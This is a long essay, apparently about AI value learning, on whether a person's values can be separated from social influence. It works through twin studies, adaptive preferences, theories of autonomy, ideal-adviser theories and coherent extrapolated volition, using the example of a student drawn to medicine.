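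Adults differ a great deal. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average and almost never rejected an offer, however low. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58% on average. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together, while a player's own wealth, age or sex predicted little.

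Some part of sharing may be innate, even though how often people share varies between societies. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies. Each participant chose either to keep two rewards or to keep one and give the other to an absent stranger. About 54% of the American adults gave one away, compared with 20% of the Shuar of Ecuador and 20% of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. Sharing nevertheless developed in a similar way across the societies, with children's choices beginning to track those of local adults after about age eight.

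Before choosing, each child watched a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. In six of the societies, some children heard that sharing was right and keeping wrong, some heard the reverse, and some heard that either was fine. Children who heard that sharing was right shared substantially more than those who heard that either was fine, and children who heard that keeping was right shared less. In the best-fitting statistical model, responsiveness to these messages developed in the same way everywhere. So a common willingness to follow norms could produce different amounts of sharing in societies with different norms.

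This is the best evidence for an innate drive whose content other people supply, but a universal behavior isn't necessarily innate. Children everywhere might learn to follow norms because every society rewards them for doing what adults call right. The increase with age was also modest, and it appeared for the generous message but not reliably for the selfish one. A child who has just heard an adult call something wrong may also avoid it briefly without wanting it any less.

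### What twins can tell us

Twin studies seem to offer a more direct way to separate nature from upbringing. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genetic differences probably contribute to it. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences:

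h² = Var(genetic) / Var(total)

A rough estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins' at 0.2, heritability is about 0.4.

In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (2007), Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game and estimated that genetic differences explain more than 40% of the variation in which offers people reject. A later study of Swedish twins by several of the same researchers, *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation in both charitable giving and risk-taking.

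Heritability describes differences within a population, in the range of environments its members happen to have, so the Swedish estimate doesn't mean that 40% of a Swede's sense of fairness is innate. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and environmental differences 6, so heritability is 40%. If the government then gave everyone nearly the same schooling and income, and environmental variance fell to 1, heritability would rise to 80% even though no one's genes had changed. The Swedish estimate also doesn't cover the difference between the Machiguenga and Lamalera, because no twin in the sample grew up in either society.

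Genes can also affect a trait through how other people treat those who carry them. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Illiteracy there would be heritable, although a school policy causes it. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* similarly argues that scores predicting people's outcomes from their DNA can obscure cultural influences and structural disadvantages. An ambition to become a doctor may be "heritable" in the same way if teachers treat students with a certain build or temperament as future doctors.

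Defenders of richer innate values have used heritability against Turner, as in *The heritability of human values*. But values could run in families for genetic reasons even if genes don't specify them. Genes that make someone more anxious, or more sensitive to praise, would lead her to learn different values from her neighbour's. Twin studies give good reason to think that people don't start out alike, but they can't show what anyone would have wanted with no environment at all.

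### Taking the social input away

Nobody can raise a child without an environment, but some children have grown up with very little of one. In 2000 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began to follow 136 children in Romanian orphanages, where there were few staff and no child had a regular caregiver. Because Bucharest had very few foster families, the project recruited and paid its own. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to these families and left the other half in ordinary institutional care. They also followed a group of local children who lived with their own parents.

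The children who stayed in institutions showed damage, which is evidence against the idea that social influence covers up a truer self. At four and a half, their average IQ was about 73, compared with 81 for the foster children and 109 for children who had never been in an institution. At three and a half, about 18% of them had a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with 49% of the foster children and 65% of the children who had never been in an institution. Children who had lived in institutions were also more likely to walk off with a stranger who came to the door. A small child's preference for the people close to her looks as natural as any she has, but it seems to form only if she has such people in her life.

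Besides lacking social pressure, the orphanages gave children too little conversation, play and comfort, so the study can't show what would happen to a well-loved child whom nobody pushed toward any career. It does count against the idea that we could find someone's real preferences by removing all of other people's influence, because at some point there would no longer be a person with preferences of the usual sort.

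Birdsong gives the same result, but only over several generations. Young zebra finches without a tutor grow up to sing an abnormal song. Fehér and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, had such birds tutor young finches, which then tutored the next generation. Within three or four generations, the song had moved back toward the normal one. So innate biases can be real and fairly specific even when no isolated individual displays them, and they may appear only in what a series of learners converges on. If something similar holds for human values, researchers should look for innate ones in what many cultures have in common.

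### Building on evolutionary psychology

The best version of the proposal takes something like innate drives as its baseline. It would have an AI learn human values from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mental traits that natural selection gave our species. People share nearly all their genes, so they should share most of the mental mechanisms behind their moral intuitions. The proposal defines "human values" as whatever those mechanisms lead the great majority of people to agree on, along with everyday preferences such as liking flowers, parks and mild weather. On this view, an AI that plans a city should include flowers simply because people like them.

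The proposal handles the evidence above better than one might expect because it can count a conditional disposition as part of human nature. If people who grow up in danger reliably care more about social cohesion, and if that tendency is an adaptation, then the rule "in danger, weigh cohesion more heavily" is itself a human value. The baseline is then the function in the earlier formula that turns experiences into wants, rather than a set of wants, and Turner's argument doesn't apply to that function. The proposal also gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some options above others and leaves the rest unranked where people's natures lead them to disagree.

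It therefore doesn't settle the student's choice between medicine and engineering, which may be the right result. It also doesn't settle many political questions, on which people are often evenly divided and can't all get what they want. A more awkward problem is that the function's output depends on the conditions in which people grow up, and a powerful AI would help determine those conditions for the next generation. A rule that people in danger value cohesion doesn't settle whether the AI should put them in danger. If the AI only had to satisfy whatever values resulted, it could choose the upbringing that produced the most easily satisfied people.

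Using innate drives as a baseline also requires deciding which drives to include, because natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread. Spite may be one of these drives. Someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money to make another person poorer, and it is hard to say how much of this is fairness and how much is malice. In Zizzo and Oswald's (2001) *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, most players gave up some of their own money to destroy other players' money. The players were adults who could have learned to be spiteful, so the experiment doesn't prove that spite is innate. But anyone who counts kinder impulses as human nature because they are widespread should be ready to count spite for the same reason.

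Partiality toward our own group is more plausibly innate, though we still learn from experience which group is ours. Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006), in *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing*, found that three-month-olds who had seen almost only faces of their own race looked longer at those faces, while babies who had grown up among both black and white people showed no preference. Favouring relatives is probably older still, though not always as strong as one might guess. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, report that children may favour kin when sharing food, but that most pairs who shared did so reciprocally, whether or not they were related.

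Most people who think about it would not want an AI to act on everyone's spite, or to help each tribe against the next. Defenders of the evolutionary proposal reply that our instincts suit groups of one or two hundred, and that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, the sensible "tribe" is the whole species and perhaps its pets. This is a good reason to include everyone, but it comes from thinking about the consequences of not doing so rather than from the drive itself, so anyone who accepts it is using reflection to overrule the baseline. Reflection is also needed to decide how to treat the few percent of people whose genes may give them different drives, since a description of what is typical can't settle what anyone owes them.

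Innate drives still have some authority. Hunger, pain and loneliness hurt people in every culture, and an AI would be making a terrible mistake if it took a starving man's resignation as proof that he didn't want food. But we would feed him because of what starvation does to him, and that harm would matter just as much if his hunger were learned.

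## Adaptive preferences and the person free of social pressure

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to restricted options or unjust conditions. An example is a starving man in a famine who no longer minds going without food. It is natural to think that his real preference is the one he would have had without the famine. By the same reasoning, another candidate for a baseline is what a person would want if nobody had put objectionable pressure on her.

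The word "objectionable" is necessary because removing all social influence would remove affection and conversation along with bullying, and the Romanian orphanages showed that children are harmed without affection and conversation. Theories of autonomy, or self-government, don't require removing all social influence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* and the philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), both grant that nobody creates her desires out of nothing. These theories try to separate the influences that make a desire less a person's own from those that don't.

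### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox decides that some grapes are sour and stops wanting them, only because he can't reach them. This spares him the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Elster thought this process undermines autonomy because it works "behind the back" of the person. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, like a runner with a ruined knee who teaches herself to love swimming.

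The fox and the runner both changed their wants to suit their options, so it is hard to say why only the fox's change is a problem. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three answers in Elster and thinks none of them works as it stands. The first is that the fox's change has a cause, but the runner's has one too. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, which hardly threatens autonomy. The third is that drives shape the fox's wants while meta-preferences shape the runner's, but a meta-preference can also be the product of adaptation.

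Colburn traces the problem to Elster's failure to define autonomy. Elster settled for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left once we remove the desires that bad mechanisms produced. Colburn objects that we can't tell which mechanisms are bad unless we already have some idea of what autonomy is.

His own proposal is that covert influence reduces autonomy. An influence is covert if it explains a desire only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. A woman who learns of the trick may disown the craving or find another reason to want ice cream, but the trick alone no longer explains her desire. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. The runner, by contrast, knows exactly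 why she took up swimming, and this doesn't change her preference for it.

By this standard, there may be nothing wrong with the 18-year-old's wish to be a doctor. Even if her aunt's delight made medicine attractive, she may know that and still want to be a doctor. The influence is covert only if she thinks she wants to heal people and couldn't keep wanting medicine for the approval once she realized that approval was her reason.

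### People reconciled to deprivation

The fox in the fable wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have been badly off for so long that they may have no earlier preference to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* retells Nussbaum's case of Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought a husband's violence was painful and bad, but also something a woman dependent on a man has to put up with. Nussbaum sees adaptive preferences as the product of lifelong habituation.

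Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, treats Sen and Nussbaum's objection as separate from Elster's worry about autonomy. Much of their objection concerns how to measure well-being. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptive preferences are a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure. If a woman who has always been poor says she is content, a government that measures well-being by contentment will conclude that she needs nothing.

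Lifelong habituation is a much bigger obstacle to finding a baseline than sour grapes. We could in principle find out what the fox wanted before he jumped for the grapes. But to find out what Vasanti would have wanted, we would have to imagine a girl who grew up with other expectations of marriage, and there are many possible expectations to choose from.

### When accepting a bad deal is reasonable

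The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders misdiagnose adaptive preferences in poor and oppressed women. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011; reviewed by Ann Cudd in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), she drops Elster's requirement that these preferences form unconsciously or irrationally. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that we believe the person might give up if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

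One mistake she describes is treating a choice among bad options as evidence of what someone wants overall. A woman may have unprotected sex with a husband who could infect her with HIV because, if she refused, she might lose his income and be physically harmed. It would be wrong to infer that she doesn't care about her health. Another mistake is taking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

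Both mistakes are easy to make about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women veil in public and live in relative seclusion. The philosopher Uma Narayan reports that the women know how much this limits their education and movement, but also value the standing it gives them. They seem to understand the trade-off better than most people who want to free them from it. Khader adds, in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), that women in Narayan's example depend partly on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity.

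H. E. Baber, in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), argues that the usual talk of adaptive preferences rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is. If a woman accepts the best of several bad options, she may still prefer a better one that nobody has offered her. In that case her preferences haven't adapted, and we can discover them by asking her about options she doesn't have, without imagining a different upbringing. This probably describes many real cases, but not that of someone who has never thought of the alternative as something she could want.

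Khader also objects to describing women with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, because the description locates the problem in their heads instead of their circumstances and encourages the view that oppressed people are poor judges of their own interests. Other philosophers find it disrespectful to contradict a competent woman's own view of what matters in her life, especially when Western writers do it to women elsewhere. Cudd replies that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how we ought to treat people. It may be wrong or useless to tell someone to abandon her culture's values, but it doesn't follow that she holds them autonomously. Cudd is right about the logic, but anyone who plans to act on the judgment that a woman lacks autonomy, such as an aid worker, still has good reason to worry about getting it wrong.

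### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 looking at a person's desires about her own desires. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire move her to act. On this view, as course notes from Pomona College explain, the unwilling addict isn't free because the will he acts on isn't the will he wants to have. In Frankfurt's later work on wholehearted identification, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it without reservation.

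On this test, the student's ambition is her own if she is wholeheartedly glad that she wants to be a doctor, but not if she thinks "that's my mother talking". The source of the ambition doesn't matter, so it can be her own even if Byrnes is right that it came from approval.

Philosophers often use Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife as an example of oppression. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems entirely unambivalent about this, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Many feminist philosophers think the test must be flawed if she can pass it.

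Marilyn Friedman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If higher-order desires have authority, her real self is the one that wants to obey. Friedman doubts this, and it seems at least as likely that the woman's dislike of washing up is her own and that her family taught her to be ashamed of it.

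Frankfurt's approach also faces a regress. If a desire is mine because I have a second-order desire in favour of it, something must make the second-order desire mine too. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reads Frankfurt's emphasis on wholeheartedness as his answer to the regress. Even if wholeheartedness ends the regress, it is unclear why a wholehearted attitude should have authority when someone's upbringing produced it. According to *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, Sarah Buss and Peter Railton have each taken the regress as a reason to stop explaining autonomy through deliberation or endorsement.

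In the manipulation problem, a hypnotist implants both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. A student hypnotized into wanting to be a doctor, and into wholeheartedly endorsing that desire, would pass Frankfurt's test as easily as a student who came to the same desire after years of thought.

### What she would make of the history

Christman's remedy was to consider how a desire developed. In his early version, a desire is authentic if the person paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. By 2009 he had changed the condition to non-alienation. A person is alienated from a basic commitment if, after lengthy and undistorted reflection on its history, she would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

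The hypnotised student would probably be appalled to learn about the hypnotist, so she fails the test, as she should. But a more thorough hypnotist could also have made her enthusiastic about hypnosis, and she would then pass unless Christman counted that enthusiasm as a distortion of her reflection. To do that, he would need to explain which attitudes distort reflection and which are simply part of the person reflecting.

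The ordinary student might be touched to learn how much her aunt's delight influenced her preference, but feel very differently if she learned that her parents had been hiding letters from an engineering school. Frankfurt's test gives the same verdict on both histories as long as her present attitudes are the same, whereas Christman's could give opposite verdicts.

The Deferential Wife is still a problem for Christman's account. Paul Benson objected to it using the example of another 18-year-old, who excels at college and has many friends but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. Benson argued that norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained in her that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched them taking hold. The wife, too, might look back on her training in deference and feel grateful to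 her mother for it. Quante adds that Christman's condition rules out only deep alienation, so someone could have real misgivings about a commitment and still count as autonomous.

### Autonomy that depends on other people

Relational accounts of autonomy give other people a larger role. Some relational theorists make the causal claim that parents, teachers and friends help a person become autonomous and that bad relationships can hinder that development. Others make the constitutive claim that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is.

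Marina Oshana holds a constitutive view, on which autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her verdict that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. If the student's parents will throw her out unless she studies medicine, then on Oshana's view the threat reduces her autonomy even if she would have chosen medicine anyway. A classmate with the same ambition and more relaxed parents may be fully autonomous.

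Westlund thinks that being autonomous means being disposed to answer to others for one's commitments. On this view, the student is autonomous, even with overbearing parents, if she can take a sceptical engineering teacher's questions seriously and reply to them, so Westlund and Oshana could disagree about her. They agree that the wife, who would probably answer any challenge with her husband's reasons, is not autonomous. But Westlund allows that another woman could autonomously accept a subordinate position if she were prepared to engage with critics, even if they never persuaded her.

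Khader rejects accounts like Oshana's, in which autonomy requires better social conditions than oppressed people have. Respect for autonomy is one of the main reasons not to override people for their own good. If oppression by itself removes autonomy, then oppressed people lose some of that protection, and the women of the shrine would have less standing to refuse a reformer who wanted to close it. Khader's argument is about what feminists need the concept of autonomy for, so it may not persuade someone who thinks autonomy is simply a fact about a person, whatever the political consequences.

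### Choosing what to remove

None of these philosophers describes a person without influences. They offer ways of sorting influences, and to construct the person free of objectionable pressure, we have to choose one of them first. On Oshana's, we would imagine the Deferential Wife with real control over her money and movements, but with the same upbringing, and she might go on deferring to her husband. Hill thinks that her failing is a lack of respect for herself as a moral equal. On his view we would have to imagine away whatever taught her to value herself so little, and the woman we ended up with might leave him. Susan Babbitt argues that the wife wouldn't choose differently even with full information and a vivid imagination, because deference is part of her sense of who she is. (This is also a problem for theories that identify a person's good with what she would want if fully informed.)

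This proposed baseline therefore has the fault that Colburn found in Elster's account of autonomy. It is what remains of a person's preferences once objectionable pressure is removed, and nobody can work that out before deciding which pressures are objectionable. That decision already requires values, which we hoped to learn from the baseline.

Even people who agreed on which social pressures to remove would have to choose what replaces them. A girl who isn't taught to defer will still be taught something, and there are many decent ways to bring up a child. Raised in one of these ways, the Deferential Wife might have become a judge. Raised in another, she might have married the same man but argued with him. There may be no single answer to what she would have wanted, in which case this baseline fails the existence test at the level of detail we care about.

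### A thin standard

Defenders can reply that some values are safe to assume, at least if we count only deception, coercion and severe deprivation as objectionable. Narayan holds a view close to this. She would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments makes it without being literally coerced. Buss similarly presumes that people are autonomous unless something like intense pain, fear or depression is distorting their reasoning. People who disagree about religion or marriage can still accept a standard like this, and a government that follows it can't easily dismiss choices it dislikes.

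This is a good reply. A thin standard isn't neutral, but it relies on one of the least controversial moral assumptions, that it is wrong to lie to people, threaten them or starve them.

The Deferential Wife meets a minimal standard as long as nobody deceived or threatened her, and so does Benson's student with her cosmetics. Critics complain that such a standard overlooks the subtler ways gender norms affect people. A defender might accept this and argue that a baseline shouldn't settle such contested cases in advance.

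Applying the standard can also bring back some of the disagreement. If the student's parents will pay only for medical school, they may be coercing her or just declining to give her a present, depending on what parents owe an 18-year-old. People could also disagree about whether an aunt who talks about the lives she has saved, but never about the night shifts, is deceiving her niece.

One advantage of a thin standard is that we can sometimes remove the pressure instead of imagining its absence. We can feed the starving man and ask him again. Khader's definition similarly depends partly on whether people would change their preferences after experiencing better conditions. If Vasanti had a safe place to live and an income of her own, what she then said about marriage would be better evidence than any guess about an alternative childhood. Her preference would be new and partly shaped by the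 people who helped her, so it wouldn't be an unshaped baseline. But it would have some claim to authority, because she could express it without fear of being beaten or left destitute.

A student may want to be a doctor because her family admires doctors. If her family has neither lied to her nor threatened her, the thin standard leaves her ambition intact, including the influence of their admiration. If something is wrong with wanting to be a doctor for that reason, she will have to discover it by reflecting on what she wants.

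## Whether idealisation removes the effects of upbringing

Some philosophers and AI researchers hope that facts and careful thought will correct any harm done by a socially shaped start. On this view, the student's family may have tilted her toward medicine, but if she learned enough and thought for long enough, she would drop whatever she had no good reason to keep. A bad guess at the length of a table can be corrected by measuring it, because the table has a length whatever anyone guesses. On many of these theories, however, there is no separate fact about what the student should want. Her values are whatever she ends up with after the correction, so it matters a great deal whether her starting point still affects the result.

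### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt tried to criticise desires using only facts and logic. He proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt barred evaluative language, rewards, punishments, relaxation techniques and the influence of anyone's prestige, because each could bring in someone else's values. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise.

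Brandt based this on the psychology of conditioning. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may fear all dogs, but the fear should shrink if she keeps reminding herself how other dogs differ from the one that bit her. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives examples of the other kinds of desire that Brandt thought might disappear. Some rest on false beliefs, as when a man wants to be a stockbroker to please parents who care more about his happiness than his income. Some come from severe deprivation in childhood, such as a drive for wealth in someone who grew up poor. Others come from advertising or cultural bias rather than experience, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that the person might well enjoy.

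The student may have a dislike of this kind. If everyone around her admires doctors, she may look down on laboratory work she has never seen. Brandt would ask her to imagine a technician's day in detail, many times, without her aunt present. If she came to like the job, thinking about the facts would have removed one effect of her upbringing.

Piper doubts that such desires would generally fade. A rich woman who reflects on her childhood poverty may congratulate herself on how far she has come and want money more than before. Or the desire may be so deep in her character that no amount of reflection would weaken it.

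Brandt also had to stop the procedure from removing too much, since affection for one's mother and a liking for Christmas carols are products of conditioning too. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* recounts that Brandt saw the problem: virtually every learned desire would be irrational if reflection only had to be conceivably able to weaken it. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper objects that this is no real distinction, because what "would" happen is still hypothetical. That seems too quick. Almost any change in desire is conceivable, but whether the student would warm to laboratory work after a month of picturing it depends on her psychology, and she could find out by trying.

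Brandt's solution is flawed because it lets a desire pass the test merely by resisting change. He accepted that desires count as rational if they resist extinction because a person learned them so firmly at an early age. Sennett replies with the example of an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends, knows exactly why, and still wants to drink. Brandt's definition makes this desire rational, along with every desire of an adult so severely psychotic that facts have no effect on her. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the procedure neither weakens nor strengthens. Resistance to change would then no longer count in a desire's favour, but this leaves open what to do with non-rational desires, which may include much of what a person's family taught her.

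Cognitive psychotherapy therefore works least well on the effects of upbringing that we most need to remove. It may well get rid of a craving that came from one advertisement, but the lessons that a child hears earliest, most often and from the people she loves are the most likely to survive it.

### The ideal adviser

Brandt's theory is one of a family of theories on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she were better informed. Loeb (1995) explains their appeal by two intuitions, that a person's good should have some connection to her motives and that motives resting on a mistake should not settle it. According to Murphy (1999), defenders of desire-based theories of well-being apparently agreed by the end of the 1990s that the desires that count are those a person would have in some hypothetical situation, not her actual ones.

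A fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one, so her desires are an imperfect guide to what is good for him. A LessWrong forum post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for him to look up the session times, but his fully informed self already knows them and so doesn't want to. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. Rosati (1995) groups the accounts of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

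The student's adviser starts out as the student and learns a great deal. If the student wants to be a doctor because she thinks doctors are home by six, the adviser will know that she is mistaken. If she wants it because she has come to care about being admired, her desire need not rest on such a mistake. The adviser will know how that concern arose, but how the adviser judges it depends on her own other attitudes.

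Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses two examples to distinguish correcting a mistake about what one values from learning why one values it. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is an unconscious robot that aliens made, and once he learns this he has no reason to worry about its happiness. Betty is passionate about a cause and doesn't realise that her passion comes from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she knew, she would reject it. Alfred was failing to get what he wanted, whereas Betty's discovery would change her mind only because she already objects to being moved in that way. Someone without that objection might learn the same thing about herself and carry on with a cause she now loves.

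Rosati remarks that ideal-adviser accounts seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives, since the adviser knows what each would be like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no adviser could do this. As crazy88's post summarises his argument, some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one can make it impossible to live another without bias. After thirty years as a surgeon, for example, the student couldn't experience life in a fishing town the way someone who had never heard medicine praised would. The adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, her other lives would have altered her perspective, and the process might drive her mad.

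Full information about a fishing-town childhood would have to include how things seem to someone with that childhood. If one viewpoint can't contain the reactions formed by both upbringings, the student's adviser will judge the alternative upbringing with reactions that her own family helped to form.

Sobel also objected that an idealised self changes over time, so there may be many advisers who disagree and seemingly no principled way to choose among them. He added that an adviser who had grown used to perfection might decide that her original, limited self would be better off dead.

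The LessWrong post offers a partial answer based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the student, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and a selection of them would vote and trade with each other. No version has to live more than one life, and voting is a way to combine their views. It is less clear how the parliament would deal with the adviser who thinks the student is better off dead. Its members would also judge lives they hadn't lived, and someone would have to choose the members. If they all start as the 18-year-old, they have all had the same upbringing. We could add versions who start at age three and grow up in other families, but then we would have to decide how many seats the girl from the fishing town should get.

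AI designers may not need a complete answer, as crazy88 and the post's co-author point out. A designer only needs a procedure accurate enough to lead to a good future, whereas a philosopher who defines someone's good as the adviser's verdict needs that verdict to be plausible in every case. The student might reasonably trust the parliament more than her present opinion even if its members were chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

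### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

The condition about knowing more works as it does for the ideal adviser. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The condition about being the people we wished we were goes further. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished as he wishes, the plan would horrify him, so the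 AI should not count the killing among the things he wants.

Growing up farther together adds social influence. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people would affect each other, rather than what each person would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. His reasons were partly that people predictably will affect each other, and partly that the model should capture the social forces that help to make people nice. Evidence from the Romanian orphanages supports his objection to modelling people in isolation. But a procedure with this condition can't recover what the student wanted before anyone influenced her, because her extrapolated self would continue to grow up among other people, possibly including her aunt's extrapolated self.

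That could help her if the people around her grew wiser and stopped admiring doctors for their status, but it could also entrench a prejudice they all share. Yudkowsky provides two safeguards. The extrapolation may leave out social influences judged not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, and it should count only the desires that a person would want it to count. Both safeguards rely on people's own attitudes, extrapolated to some degree, to decide which influences to exclude.

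A commenter on crazy88's post describes how an AI might carry out the basic step. The AI would build a model that predicts a person's decisions, separate the values in the model from the beliefs, and replace the beliefs with its own, more accurate ones. If someone is about to drink bleach he thinks is water, the corrected model will choose water. The same step would correct the student's beliefs about medicine but wouldn't change the concern for prestige she got from her family. The commenter admits that an accurate model of a person would be messy and that extracting coherent values from it isn't trivial.

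### Many ways to idealise, and the order of the steps

Carlsmith thinks idealisation faces a deeper problem because people's values are tangled up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking. He contrasts people with an imagined robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular slot in its program. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed while leaving the slot alone, and be sure that we hadn't changed its values. People have no such slot, so the idealisation has to determine what their values are, and we can't judge it by whether it preserves those values.

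Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it she would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her idealised self should read it. One possible test is to distrust any process that would have been just as persuasive with a different message. But Carlsmith notes that love of one's family and home town fails this test to some extent, since a child raised elsewhere would have loved other people and another town. If we applied the test strictly, it would remove a person's love for her parents along with the effects of any propaganda.

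The order of the steps in someone's reflection may matter too. In an invented example, the student wants to be a doctor partly for service (weight 0.4) and partly for prestige (weight 0.6). Step X is a month on a hospital ward, which adds 0.3 to the weight of service if she still cares about service when she gets there. In step Y, she resolves her mixed motives by permanently discarding the one with less weight.

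| Order | After one step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | service 0.7, prestige 0.6 | service 0.7 |
| Y, then X | prestige 0.6 | prestige 0.6 |

She starts with the same weights and takes the same two steps in both cases, but ends up caring only about service in one and only about prestige in the other.

An obvious remedy is to forbid permanent decisions until she has all the information, so that X always comes before Y. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the effect of her upbringing. If the two weights start out adding up to 1 and service starts at s, then service survives only if

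s + 0.3 > 1 − s

which means that s must be above 0.35. Students who start at 0.4 and at 0.9 both end up caring only about service, so the procedure does remove the difference between them. But suppose the student's family had talked slightly more about status, and she had started with 0.3 for service and 0.7 for prestige. After the month on the ward she would have 0.6 for service, still less than 0.7, and she would keep prestige. In her case, reflection would turn a small effect of upbringing into a complete one.

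Nobody knows how often real reflection works like this. Carlsmith suspects that even the order in which someone receives information could matter, because reading a particular novel or having a particular experience first may change how she interprets later ones. He doesn't think full information can settle the matter, since someone could have it and still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake.

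The student could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about her career, and her present choice could be a mistake. We could instead use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but Carlsmith points out that this is circular and that far too many procedures would pass this test. Brainwashing could pass if it left her as grateful as the thorough hypnotist's student.

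### Where the standards of reflection come from

Even with an agreed procedure, the student needs standards for deciding which of her wants to keep. If Byrnes is right that meta-preferences come mostly from Approval Reward, other people have shaped those standards too. His *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes how reflection lets people act on the desires they endorse by planning ways around their urges, sometimes with large effects on behaviour. On this view, the longer the student thinks about what sort of person to be, the closer she may come to what her friends and idols would admire, so she would probably keep her ambition but might lose her fondness for lying in bed.

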